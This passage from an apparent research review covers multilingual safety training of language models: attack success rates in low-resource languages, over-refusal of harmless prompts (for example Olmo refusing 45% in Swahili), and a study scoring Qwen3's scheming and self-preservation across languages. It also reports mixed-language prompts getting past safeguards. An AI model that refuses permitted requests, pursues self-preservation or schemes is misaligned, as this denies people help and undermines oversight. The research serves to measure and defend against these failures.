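| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All twelve | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Even with equal data in all twelve languages, attack success rates remained higher in the low-resource group. Premise 1 barely holds here, because training removed about 90% of attack success in those languages for the small model and 99% for the large one.

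The value of adding safety data in the weaker languages themselves is less clear. It helped the 70B model a lot, but the 8B model did better in those languages when trained on English alone. The models had also learned to refuse before this training, so some of it may have restored that earlier behaviour.

In RefusEU's training pairs, the preferred response is always a refusal, which makes a low attack success rate easier to achieve. A later test of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on RefusEU found an attack success rate of 0.0% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, none of which is in the dataset. The test included no harmless prompts, so it is unclear whether the safety training transferred extremely well to these languages or the model was refusing nearly everything.

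### Harmful prompts from templates

That later test comes from *How I Aligned Your Model*, in which Max Neuwinger, Hanna Yukhymenko and Imanol Schlag also ran the broadest training experiment so far. Their dataset, MSafeTemp, has training prompts in 44 languages, including Amharic, Yoruba and Swahili.

Because language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts, Neuwinger and colleagues took the harmful part out before translation:

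1. A language model, Gemma-4-31B, replaces the words that make an English prompt harmful with labelled blanks. A request for a message urging students to bully a classmate becomes a request for a message urging GROUP to join in ACTIVITY against VICTIM.
2. Gemma translates this template and writes two paraphrases of it in the target language. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, checks that the meaning and the blanks have survived.
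3. Gemma fills the blanks with harmful content, up to five times per template. One German version asks football fans to harass a referee.
4. Gemma fills the same blanks with harmless content, which gives an innocent request in almost the same words.
5. Where the template allows it, Gemma also writes a version with local names and issues. The German one calls on a real far-right movement to harass naturalised citizens.

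GPT-OSS-120B then checked the finished prompts. It rejected nearly half of the training-set candidates that were meant to be harmless, because they were still unsafe or no longer made sense.

Local versions of a prompt can expose failures that translations miss. Olmo-3-7B refused all five generic German versions of the bullying prompt but wrote the far-right appeal that a local version requested. After training on MSafeTemp, it refused that request too.

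The harmless prompts are the weakest part of the dataset. Fluent speakers with experience in safety work checked samples in 11 languages, none of them African. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a fictional or softened request still seemed harmful. Some of the over-refusal reported below may therefore be justified.

Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several models that already followed instructions, and report per-language results for three of them: Apertus-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained Apertus on about 208,000 harmful prompts with refusals, 201,000 harmless prompts with answers and 1.85 million ordinary instructions. They trained Olmo and Llama each on a 400,000-example sample of the same mix. That sample would contain fewer than 1,000 harmful prompts per language if they were spread evenly.

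The next stage was DPO on each model's own answers. Pairs for harmful prompts ranked a refusal above an unsafe answer, while pairs for harmless prompts ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. By this stage Apertus complied with so few harmful prompts that 91% of its 58,272 pairs were for harmless ones, so DPO mostly corrected over-refusal.

### Trained and held-out languages

The main test uses 200 prompts from HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, each in 60 languages. Sixteen of these languages are held out. The table gives average attack success rates on the translated prompts, excluding English.

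| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 held-out languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

The held-out languages improved almost as much as the trained ones. Many of them have a close relative in the training data. Catalan resembles Spanish, Bosnian is very close to Croatian, and Urdu shares much of its grammar and everyday vocabulary with Hindi. But a relative is not essential, since Basque and Georgian have none among the 44 languages and Apertus's rate still fell from 13.7% in both to 1.7% in Basque and 1.3% in Georgian.

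How well refusals transfer also depends on the model. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that training only on high-resource languages left Gemma-2-9B with an attack success rate of 1.16% and Qwen3-8B with a rate of 5.88% on the same multilingual test. On a second test, Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.39%.

Two other judges gave similar results for MSafeTemp when they regraded a sample of 5,000 answers from Apertus and Llama. Each found that attack success fell in both models. They agreed with the original judge on only 71% and 74% of the answers to harmful prompts, mainly because the original judge was stricter, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact rates.

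The training also made the models worse at maths. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in English, Llama's score fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, Apertus's from 63.3% to 51.4% and Olmo's from 83.0% to 76.2%. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of the ordinary instructions in the mix caused the drop.

### The weakest languages one by one

Averages over dozens of mostly European languages can hide failures in a few African ones. In the table, "attack" is the attack success rate and "harmless" is the share of matched harmless prompts the model refused, both measured before and after training. Hausa and Zulu are held-out languages.

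| Language | Apertus, attack | Apertus, harmless | Olmo, attack | Olmo, harmless | Llama, attack | Llama, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 31.8 → 1.3 | 0.0 → 4.3 | 5.8 → 23.1 | 0.6 → 0.0 | 15.3 → 3.6 | 0.0 → 4.5 |
| Yoruba | 26.7 → 1.2 | 0.0 → 27.3 | 15.7 → 2.6 | 0.6 → 9.7 | 20.4 → 2.4 | 0.0 → 14.7 |
| Swahili | 13.9 → 1.4 | 7.1 → 10.5 | 20.3 → 1.0 | 0.3 → 45.1 | 16.8 → 2.6 | 5.8 → 5.6 |
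| Hausa (held out) | 11.1 → 6.9 | 3.8 → 0.0 | 19.4 → 6.0 | 1.2 → 13.7 | 8.7 → 3.6 | 10.4 → 7.7 |
| Zulu (held out) | 12.4 → 9.7 | 3.3 → 0.0 | 16.7 → 3.2 | 0.3 → 10.1 | 26.9 → 6.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

Premise 1 fails for Apertus if attack success is the only measure. After training, its attack success rates in Amharic, Yoruba and Swahili were between 1.2% and 1.4%, about the same as in French (1.1%). Apertus may already have recognised much of the harm. Other models seem to have done so when Aziz and colleagues restored many of their refusals with 32 examples of each kind.

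The drops in Amharic and Yoruba are smaller than they look, though. In an earlier run in the same paper, untrained Apertus scored only 4.9% in Amharic and 9.6% in Yoruba. That run counted every answer, while the later one probably left out garbled text, such as endless repetition. If so, only about 15% of Apertus's original Amharic answers were coherent enough to grade. Across all prompts sent, the Amharic rate would then have fallen from 4.9% to at most 1.3%, a clear but much less dramatic improvement.

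Apertus learned far less in Hausa and Zulu, and these two languages account for most of the gap between its trained and held-out averages. Without them, the held-out average after training would be 1.4% instead of 2.3%. Apertus also stopped refusing harmless prompts in both languages, so it does not seem to have become more cautious in them. This suggests that refusals don't transfer well to a language the model is weak in, and that examples in that language can make up for this, as they did in Amharic and Yoruba.

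Two results are reasons for caution. On the prompts with local names, the attack success rate against Apertus in Hausa fell from 17.0% to 0.0%, although that test is much smaller. Llama and Olmo also improved a lot in Zulu without any Zulu safety data. Retraining Apertus with Zulu safety data would show whether it had lacked safety examples in Zulu or understanding of the language.

The rise in refusals of harmless prompts was most consistent in Yoruba. All three models became much safer in it, but they also began refusing harmless prompts, which they had almost never done before. This would be expected if the models could detect the topic of a request but not its intent. The data may be part of the cause, since MSafeTemp has less than half as much harmless material in Yoruba as in English but nearly as much harmful material. If the training sample kept those proportions, it contained relatively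 more refusals in Yoruba. Apertus's 27.3% figure may also rest on very few answers, because the paper warns that at least one language had fewer than 30 gradable answers to harmless prompts.

### Olmo in Swahili

Olmo seems to have learned to refuse Swahili prompts without understanding them. Attack success fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, a better result than Llama's or Apertus's, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. The harmful and harmless prompts share templates, so a model that reacts to the general wording of a request will refuse both.

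Llama trained on an MSafeTemp sample of the same size, with the same settings, and its attack success rate in Swahili fell from 16.8% to 2.6% while its over-refusal stayed just under 6%. MSafeTemp therefore contains enough information to teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in Swahili, so the prompts themselves are not the main problem.

This is probably because Llama started with a better grasp of Swahili. Lim and colleagues note that only 3% of Llama 3's own fine-tuning data was in languages other than English, so most of that grasp must have come from pretraining. Neuwinger and colleagues do not report how much Swahili any of the models saw. Researchers could find this out for Olmo and Apertus, whose training data is public.

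Olmo refused only 45.1% of harmless requests, so it may still distinguish them from harmful ones to some extent. The paper gives no refusal rate for harmful prompts. If Olmo refused 95% of them, its selectivity would be about 50, a real but crude ability to tell the two apart. If it refused only 45% and answered the rest with irrelevant text, its selectivity would be about zero.

Languages other than Swahili are also affected. Olmo's over-refusal rose from 1.1% to 36.2% in Korean and from 4.4% to 28.8% in Japanese, although both languages have plenty of text on the web. In English it barely changed, from 10.3% to 10.1%. Olmo seems to have learned a fairly precise rule for when to refuse in English and a cruder one in almost every other language.

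The DPO stage partly corrected over-refusal, lowering Olmo's average across all the languages from 28.4% to 19.8%. But DPO can correct a refusal only if the model writes at least one helpful answer to prefer over it. A model that writes poor Swahili will produce few such answers, so DPO corrects over-refusal least in the languages where the problem is worst.

If that is what happened, the comprehension explanation needs to be narrower. Olmo learned to refuse in Swahili despite its weak understanding of the language, but that weakness may have made it much harder for Olmo to learn which requests it should not refuse.

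### Olmo in Amharic

In Amharic, Olmo's attack success rate rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after safety training. Neuwinger and colleagues do not explain the rise. It may not be real, but if it is, it suggests that the training made the model more dangerous.

The reported rates leave out answers that were too garbled to grade. According to an appendix note, Olmo gave fewer than 30 gradable answers to harmful prompts in at least one unnamed language after training. A percentage based on so few answers can take only certain values, and among Olmo's 59 results in languages other than English, only those for Amharic, Bengali, Armenian and Basque match one of those values. The same warning applies to a second test set, which includes neither Armenian nor Basque.

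Amharic is the most likely of the four. If it is Amharic, a rate of 23.1% would mean 3 harmful answers out of 13, or 6 out of 26, even though the test sends nearly 3,000 harmful prompts in a typical language. The Swahili result does not have this small-sample problem, since a rate of 45.1% requires at least 51 answers.

Olmo almost never wrote a coherent answer in Amharic after training, which may be the experiment's clearest case of a model too weak in a language for safety data to help. Apertus and Llama both improved in Amharic with the same kind of data, so the failure is specific to Olmo in Amharic.

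### Why the 2024 experiment found so much less

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, multilingual fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful responses in low-resource languages by only about 12%. In another study, which differed in several ways, the success rate of attacks on Apertus fell by more than 90% in Amharic and Yoruba.

The studies used different judges, so their absolute rates cannot be compared. This difference is unlikely to explain the larger falls, because each study used the same judge before and after training, and the falls for MSafeTemp were also large under the two other judges.

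The choice of starting model does not explain much either. Shen and colleagues began with a model that had only been pretrained, whereas the results above come from models that already followed instructions. Neuwinger and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained-only version of Apertus, and its average attack success rate was 3.3%, compared with 3.0% for the version that already followed instructions. Leaving out the 1.85 million ordinary instructions also gave 3.0%.

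Matched harmless examples are valuable mainly because they help keep a model from refusing harmless prompts. In the Singlish study, removing harmless prompts from the last stage changed how many harmless prompts the model refused, but hardly changed how many unsafe ones it refused. Such examples can explain why Llama became safer in Swahili without refusing more harmless prompts, but not why harmful answers fell so much further than in 2024.

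That leaves the quality of the safety data and the strength of the model. The older data was unchecked translations, and its answers were not always good even in English. In MSafeTemp, a second model checked the translations, and every harmful training prompt came with a refusal. This large improvement adds to the doubts about premise 2.

The models have improved too. Llama 2 gave relevant answers to only about a quarter of low-resource prompts. The contrast between Llama and Olmo in Swahili also shows how much results depend on the model when the data is the same.

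Nobody has separated these two causes, though training Llama-2-7B on MSafeTemp would be a simple way to do it. A large improvement in Hausa or Igbo would suggest that poor safety data was the main problem in 2024. A small improvement would be harder to interpret because MSafeTemp has no training prompts in either language, so the experiment would also need new examples in both.

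## Whether more pretraining text makes safety training work

The last premise of the comprehension explanation is that safety data in a low-resource language would work if the model had first been pretrained on more text in that language. Shen and colleagues could not show this with ALMA, which had no extra pretraining on text in any of their five low-resource languages. The later successes with safety data don't show it either, because both the models and the data had improved. A test of the premise has to vary only the amount of pretraining text.

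### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers would make several copies of one pretrained model and continue pretraining each on a different amount of Hausa text, such as none, 100 million tokens and 10 billion tokens. They would add English text so that every copy trained on the same total number of tokens. All the copies would then get the same instruction training, including English safety data, followed by the same Hausa safety data. The researchers would measure selectivity in Hausa just before and after this last step, using harmful prompts and harmless ones that closely resemble them.

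gain = selectivity after the Hausa safety data − selectivity before it

Premise 4 predicts a larger gain in the copies that read more Hausa. The final score alone would not test this, as some made-up numbers show:

| If this is true | Hausa text | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data needs text to work (premise 4) | Little | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| | Much | 10 | 65 | 55 |
| Only safety data was missing | Little | 5 | 60 | 55 |
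| | Much | 10 | 65 | 55 |
| Text is enough, because English refusals then carry over | Little | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| | Much | 60 | 65 | 5 |

The copy that read the most Hausa ends at 65 in all three cases, but each case calls for different spending.

No published study appears to have tested whether adding pretraining text in a language makes safety training in that language work better. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues sorts safety methods for low-resource languages into those that change the data, the training objective or the model's internal workings, and none of these groups covers varying the pretraining text. The review does describe a large Tibetan dataset with material for every stage from pretraining to safety training, which could supply both kinds of data for such a test. So far, the evidence comes from studies that changed either the pretraining text or the safety data, but not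 both.

### Safety data without extra text

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B safety data in Hausa but no other Hausa text. They translated 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset with Google Translate and had people correct 3,000 of them. They tested the model on 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. In the table's helpfulness scores, a helpful answer gets full marks and a partly helpful one gets half. The last column shows scores for the quality of the Hausa in the answers to harmful prompts.

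| Training | Harmful prompts counted as refused | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Quality of Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on 3,000 corrected examples | 100% | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Fine-tuning on all 10,000 | 100% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO, on 3,000 | 100% | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO, on all 10,000 | 100% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

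The untrained model's near-ideal selectivity of 90.4 means little because the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts use different definitions of refusal. The judge could only mark answers to harmful prompts as safe or unsafe, so gibberish counted as a refusal. The judge had more options for harmless prompts, so gibberish did not have to count as a refusal there.

Training barely improved helpfulness, with a best score of 26.0% compared with 25.6% before. Fine-tuning taught the model to phrase refusals in better Hausa, and DPO made it refuse fewer harmless prompts but undid the improvement in its Hausa. The small gain in helpfulness fits the view that safety examples can't replace ordinary text, although the examples all came from categories of harm and so probably gave the model little practice at everyday requests.

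The study can't show whether safety data reduces harm in a language the model barely knows, because the starting score on harmful prompts was already perfect.

### Extra text without safety data

Continued pretraining can quickly improve a model's grasp of a language. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) adapted Google's Gemma-3 to Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and to Māori. They continued pretraining the Chichewa version on 433 million tokens, in equal parts Chichewa web text, English text machine-translated into Chichewa, and English text. They then trained it to follow instructions in Chichewa and English.

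Finally, they merged this Chichewa model with Google's own instruction-following version of Gemma, by combining the models' internal numbers directly:

merged = pretrained + 0.4 × (Google's version − pretrained) + 0.6 × (Chichewa version − pretrained)

The merged model keeps 40% of the changes Google made after pretraining and adds 60% of the changes from the Chichewa training. At 4 billion parameters, it scored 55% on the Belebele reading test in Chichewa, compared with 29% for Google's version, which is barely better than guessing. The merged model also scored 30% on maths word problems, up from 11%.

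Zamir and colleagues also ran safety tests, but only in English. They used ToxiGen, which covers toxic language, and BBQ, which covers social bias. Higher scores are better on both.

| Model | ToxiGen, 4B | BBQ, 4B | ToxiGen, 12B | BBQ, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's version | 81.5 | 59.3 | 86.2 | 67.4 |
| Chichewa version before merging | 42.5 | 48.7 | 60.6 | 54.4 |
| Merged model | 77.6 | 54.3 | 86.5 | 70.6 |

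Zamir and colleagues started from the version of Gemma that was only pretrained, so their model never had Google's safety training, and its low scores before merging can't be the result of forgetting it. Training the model on Chichewa text and on following instructions did not make up for the missing safety training. The scores rose once the merge added it.

Neither test measures refusals, and nobody tested the models' safety in Chichewa or Māori. Zamir and colleagues doubt that merging is enough to make a model safe in these languages, and they call for new safety data in them.

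AfriqueQwen-8B is more relevant to this question. Its developers continued its pretraining on African languages but gave it no safety training. Oppong and colleagues included it in their study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, along with Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing the two models would not isolate the effect of the African text, because they also differ in size and only Qwen2.5 has had safety training. Oppong and colleagues used AfriqueQwen only to plot its activations and left it out of their main measurements.

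In those plots, harmful prompts in Hausa, Twi and Amharic were separate from harmful English prompts, as they were in the other models. The safe prompts again came from different sources in different languages, so the plots are weak evidence of whether AfriqueQwen recognises harm.

The native speakers' notes are more useful. The speakers found that AfriqueQwen understood Hausa and Swahili better than Twi and Amharic. In Twi, it copied the prompt or made up Bible verses. In English, which it understood well, it often answered harmful requests directly.

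### Why reading more may be necessary but not enough

Poor comprehension can't explain AfriqueQwen's English answers. Most of the base Llama 2 model's on-topic answers to harmful prompts were also harmful, even in English. A model learns what a request means during pretraining and which requests to refuse during later training. A model pretrained on as much Hausa as English would still need to learn which Hausa requests to refuse, either from Hausa examples or by carrying over what it learned in English.

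A model still needs some understanding of the language, because it can't recognize harmful requests it can't read. It may get part of that understanding from a related language, so the amount of text it needs in the language itself will vary.

Further training can also weaken refusals a model has already learned, even when the new data is harmless. Alssum, Itani and colleagues found this in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), and *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) confirms it. More text in a language could therefore improve a model's comprehension while making it less safe, so the ideal experiment adds the safety data last.

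Developers can limit this kind of damage by mixing English text into the training data. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) reports that training Llama 2 on Basque alone cut its score on learning from examples in the prompt from 44.7 to 20.1. With English included, the score fell only to 43.4, and the model also did better on Basque tasks.

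In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) instead froze the parts of a model that matter most for its existing abilities. They trained chat versions of OLMo 2 on 200 million tokens in each of five languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. Ordinary training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's English chat and instruction-following scores by 34.1% on average, and freezing reduced the loss to 5.9%. The partly frozen models also did best on safety, but again the researchers tested it only in English.

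### Models that have already read many languages

If pretraining on text in a language were enough to make safety training work in it, models pretrained on many languages should be safer outside English. *How I Aligned Your Model* allows a rough check, because it also tested models not trained on its dataset. The table gives attack success rates on the HarmBench prompts in English and in 59 other languages, and the share of matched harmless prompts that each model refused.

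| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, translated | Harmless prompts refused | Training data public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% | No |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.8% | No |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.3% | 1.9% | 25.1% | Yes |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% | No |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% | No |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 10.2% | Yes |
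| Apertus-70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | 5.3% | Yes |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% | Yes |

The most informative comparison is between Apertus and Olmo. The Swiss developers of Apertus pretrained it on text in more than a thousand languages. Olmo was probably trained on much less text in weak languages, since Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the five languages they studied, including Amharic, Hausa and Igbo, as significantly underrepresented in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier generation. Yet attacks in other languages succeeded about as often against Apertus-70B as against Olmo-3.1-32B.

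Apertus's broader pretraining data may have helped in some of the weakest languages. Attacks on Apertus-70B succeeded 7% to 11% of the time in Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu, compared with 15% to 22% for Olmo. In Amharic, however, attacks succeeded slightly more often on Apertus (9.0%) than on Olmo (7.8%).

This counts against exposure alone, but it doesn't show how much exposure matters, because the models differ in several other ways.

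The models also differ in size, but bigger models were not reliably safer. Qwen3.5-27B did far better than either 70-billion-parameter model, and Apertus-70B did worse than Apertus-8B. A larger model may be better at writing a usable harmful answer. Cybercrime attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against Apertus-8B and 24.9% against Apertus-70B. For misinformation, which takes less technical skill, the rate fell from 25.1% to 11.6%.

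Differences in safety data are a more serious problem for the comparison. Alibaba has not published Qwen's training data, so outsiders can't tell whether Qwen3.5 owes its low attack success rates to more text, more safety data or both. The rate was 0.7% in Yoruba and no higher than 1.2% in any of the 60 languages. Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain this, at least in Yoruba, where the model solved about three quarters of the maths word problems in the test described earlier.

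Over-refusal matters too. GPT-OSS-20B matched Qwen's average attack success rate but refused almost a third of the harmless prompts. Even Qwen refused 17.0% of the harmless prompts in a second test set.

### What the Apertus developers' results show

The researchers behind these tests work at ETH Zurich, which helped develop Apertus, so the results are also a developer's own safety report, broken down by language. Yong and colleagues surveyed developers' reports in 2025 and found that few developers had described multilingual safety testing. The table shows selected languages. "Attack" is the attack success rate, and "harmless" is the share of harmless prompts refused.

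| Language | Apertus-70B, attack | Apertus-70B, harmless | Apertus-8B, attack | Apertus-v1.5-8B, attack | Apertus-v1.5-8B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 3.7% | 11.8% | 4.9% | 0.7% | 27.8% |
| Hungarian | 24.0% | 2.2% | 10.4% | 1.1% | 20.5% |
| Croatian | 21.5% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 2.3% | 22.3% |
| Swahili | 15.6% | 2.1% | 17.8% | 8.4% | 14.1% |
| Yoruba | 10.9% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |
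| Hausa | 9.6% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | 7.1% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 9.0% | 0.6% |

Attacks on Apertus-70B succeeded more than twice as often in Hungarian as in Hausa, although the web has far more Hungarian text. The lower rate in Hausa doesn't mean the model is safer in that language. These runs counted every answer, so garbled Hausa answers lowered the attack success rate, while the model's better Hungarian made its harmful answers usable. This pattern is consistent with models being most dangerous in languages they understand moderately well.

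The newer 8-billion-parameter version, Apertus-v1.5, best supports the idea that weak exposure to a language limits safety training. Its attack success rate fell steeply in French, Hungarian and Croatian but rose slightly in Yoruba, Hausa and Zulu, its weakest languages. It also refused many more harmless prompts in the first three languages and almost none in the last three. On a smaller set of prompts with local names and issues, attacks succeeded 38.6% of the time in Hausa and never in French or Hungarian.

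The new version may have been pretrained on too little Hausa for its safety training to carry over, or the safety training may have contained too little Hausa. Missing safety data seems to be at least part of the problem, since adding such data brought the older 8-billion-parameter model's attack success rate in Yoruba close to its rate in French.

### Correlations with language coverage

Comparing languages within a single model avoids differences in size and design between models. In Ivanova's tests of Qwen2.5-14B, described earlier, failures to refuse followed Joshi's resource classes, rising from English through Belarusian and Yoruba to Bashkir and Tajik. Premise 3 predicts this order, though five languages is a small sample. The tests provide no direct evidence about premise 4 because Ivanova added no safety data.

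Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, looked for a similar pattern in scheming, which means secretly pursuing harmful or unintended goals while appearing to cooperate. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B with Petri, an automated auditing tool. An auditor model tried to provoke bad behaviour from Qwen in long conversations, and a judge model scored the transcripts from 1 to 10 on five kinds of behaviour, including deceiving the user and trying to preserve itself.

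| Language | Average score | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.06 | 1.00 |
| English | 2.08 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 2.63 | 3.40 |
| Arabic | 2.64 | 1.00 |
| Portuguese | 2.65 | 2.60 |
| Vietnamese | 3.16 | 4.40 |

The average was 34.2% higher in the last four languages than in Chinese and English, a difference of about 0.7 points on the 10-point scale. Without the self-preservation category, the difference shrinks to about 18%.

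Truong and colleagues report that a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But their calculation treats the five scores for each language as independent, even though they share a translator and a judge. If each language counts only once, Chinese and English would have the two lowest averages by chance 1 time in 15, or about 7%, because there are 15 ways to choose two languages out of six.

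The study also did not measure language coverage. Alibaba does not publish each language's share of Qwen3's pretraining text, so Truong and colleagues inferred from technical reports on related models that Chinese and English dominate. They grouped the other four languages as medium- to low-resource. None of the four is low-resource in the way Hausa or Yoruba is, and one of them, Spanish, is among the best-supported languages in the world.

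Truong and colleagues also caution that the translations may have lost tone and slang, so Qwen may have misread some scenarios. Language instructors checked ten samples in Chinese and Spanish and found the intent intact, but the researchers report no such check for Arabic, Portuguese or Vietnamese. They add that their single judge may score some languages more harshly than others.

Even a solid correlation would not settle whether premise 4 is true. Truong and colleagues suggest that safety training concentrated on English and Chinese may have given the model a weaker safety signal in the other languages. In that case, the higher scores could come from a lack of safety data, and more pretraining text alone would not lower them.

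## Where effort should go for a given language

A developer who wants a model to be safer in Hausa can spend money in several ways. The best choice for a given language depends mainly on what the model can already do in that language, but also on whether it is less safe there than in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) covers 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Incoherent answers may explain some of the apparent safety in low-resource languages, but the result is still a reason to measure the gap before spending.

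### Seven options

| Option | What the model must already do | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining text, or a better tokenizer | Nothing in the language | Collecting text and a large training run | The model understands more but refuses no better, or loses refusals it had |
| Safety examples in the language | Work out what people want | Speakers to write or check the examples | The model refuses harmless requests on the same topics |
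| More safety data in well-understood languages | Link requests in the weak language to ones it has learned to refuse | Low, since much of the data exists | The gains stop short of the weakest languages |
| Carrying the English safety signal over | Refuse reliably in English and represent harm in a similar way in the weak language | Access to the model's weights and some translated prompts | The model can't write the language, or confuses harmful requests with look-alikes |
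| Translating requests into English for checking | Nothing, but a translator must read the language | A translation of every request | The translation loses the detail that made the request harmful |
| A separate safety classifier | Nothing, but the classifier must read the language | Labelled data and a second model to run | It misses local harms or flags harmless text |
| Limiting service in the language | Nothing, but the system must identify the language | Speakers lose a useful tool | People mix languages or use a model they have downloaded |

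The argument for pretraining first is that it alone improves the model's grasp of the language, which also helps with everything else people use the model for. Shen and colleagues reached this view after their safety training achieved little. Lemofouet and colleagues agree in their review, arguing that later methods bring only marginal gains as long as pretraining covers a language poorly. Their claim now looks too pessimistic for some models, given how much safer Apertus became in Yoruba and Amharic. Pretraining text also doesn't teach a model to refuse harmful requests, as Oppong and colleagues saw when AfriqueQwen gave harmful answers in English.

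A new tokenizer is hard to justify on safety grounds alone. The model would need further pretraining to learn what the new tokens mean, and the evidence that word-splitting causes the safety gap is weak. But a new tokenizer would make the model cheaper to run in the language, because each request would use fewer tokens.

Adding safety data in English, French or Hindi is a sensible early step because it is cheap, but developers need to check the result in each language the model understands poorly. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, training on 44 languages made responses much safer in most held-out languages. However, the newer version of Apertus is safer than the older one in French and Hungarian but not in Hausa.

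Limiting service is the most drastic option. A company could block a language, allow only low-risk uses of it, or warn people that the answers are unreliable. Users lose little when the model is useless in their language, as Qwen-2.5-7B was in Somali. Where the model is useful but unsafe, a block takes help away from people who may speak no other language. A block is also easy to get around. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which prompts that mixed languages got past GPT-3.5's safeguards up to 67% of the time and GPT-4's up to 40%.

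### Carrying the English safety signal over

If a model refuses well in English, developers can try to transfer that behaviour to other languages without writing refusals in them. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with two copies of one model. The teacher copy receives a harmful request in both English and Bengali, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student copy receives only the Bengali request. Training pushes the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

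Some tokens matter more than others, so each one gets a weight:

weight = (1 − *u*) × (1 − *p*)

Here *u* is the teacher's uncertainty, from 0 (certain) to 1 (guessing among its 32 likeliest tokens), and *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's preferred token. If *u* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.05, the weight is 0.855. With the same *u* and a *p* of 0.95, the weight is 0.045. Training therefore concentrates on places where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees.

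Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, so Swahili and Javanese were held out. The table shows results for their three lowest-resource languages on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts that native speakers checked. The failure rate counts both unsafe and invalid answers, so it is higher than the attack success rate used elsewhere.

| Model | Language | Failures before | After, training on the student's answers | After, training on the teacher's answers |
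|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Swahili | 69.5% | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Javanese | 39.4% | 5.1% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Bengali | 14.0% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Swahili | 94.9% | 67.6% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Javanese | 19.7% | 16.8% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Bengali | 22.2% | 3.8% | 4.8% |

Llama improved in Swahili even though the training included no Swahili. Most of Qwen's remaining failures in Swahili were invalid answers, which made up 57.1 points of the 63.8% in the last column. Only 6.7 points were unsafe answers. Qin and colleagues found that Qwen reasoned safely in English but could not write a valid Swahili reply. More refusal examples are unlikely to fix that, but more Swahili text might, which supports the case for pretraining.

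The method saves a little money, since generating answers with GPT-4o would have cost $650 for ordinary fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference training. Its bigger advantage is that it doesn't need an outside model that can write good refusals in the weak language, though it still needs accurate translations of the requests. It also preserved Llama's average score on a multilingual exam, at 48.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning cut the score to 17.7%. The main results don't include refusals of harmless prompts, so some of the improvement could come from the model refusing indiscriminately.

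Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, avoid training altogether. They identify a small set of neurons (single units in the network) whose activity differs most between harmful and harmless prompts, and calculate one change, Δ*W*, to the weights that feed them. The change minimises

‖*X*_harm Δ*W* − *D*‖² + γ‖*X*_safe Δ*W*‖² + λ‖Δ*W*‖²

*X*_harm holds the activations for harmful prompts in the weaker languages, and *X*_safe those for harmless prompts. *D* is the difference between the neurons' activity on harmful prompts in those languages and the target activity, taken from English. The first term closes that difference, the second leaves harmless prompts undisturbed, and the third keeps the edit small. The constants γ and λ weight the last two terms.

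Bengali and Hebrew are the two lowest-resource languages in the main results. The table shows the share of the 313 harmful prompts in each language that received an unsafe answer.

| Model | Bengali, before | Bengali, after | Hebrew, before | Hebrew, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57% | 46% | 35% | 37% |
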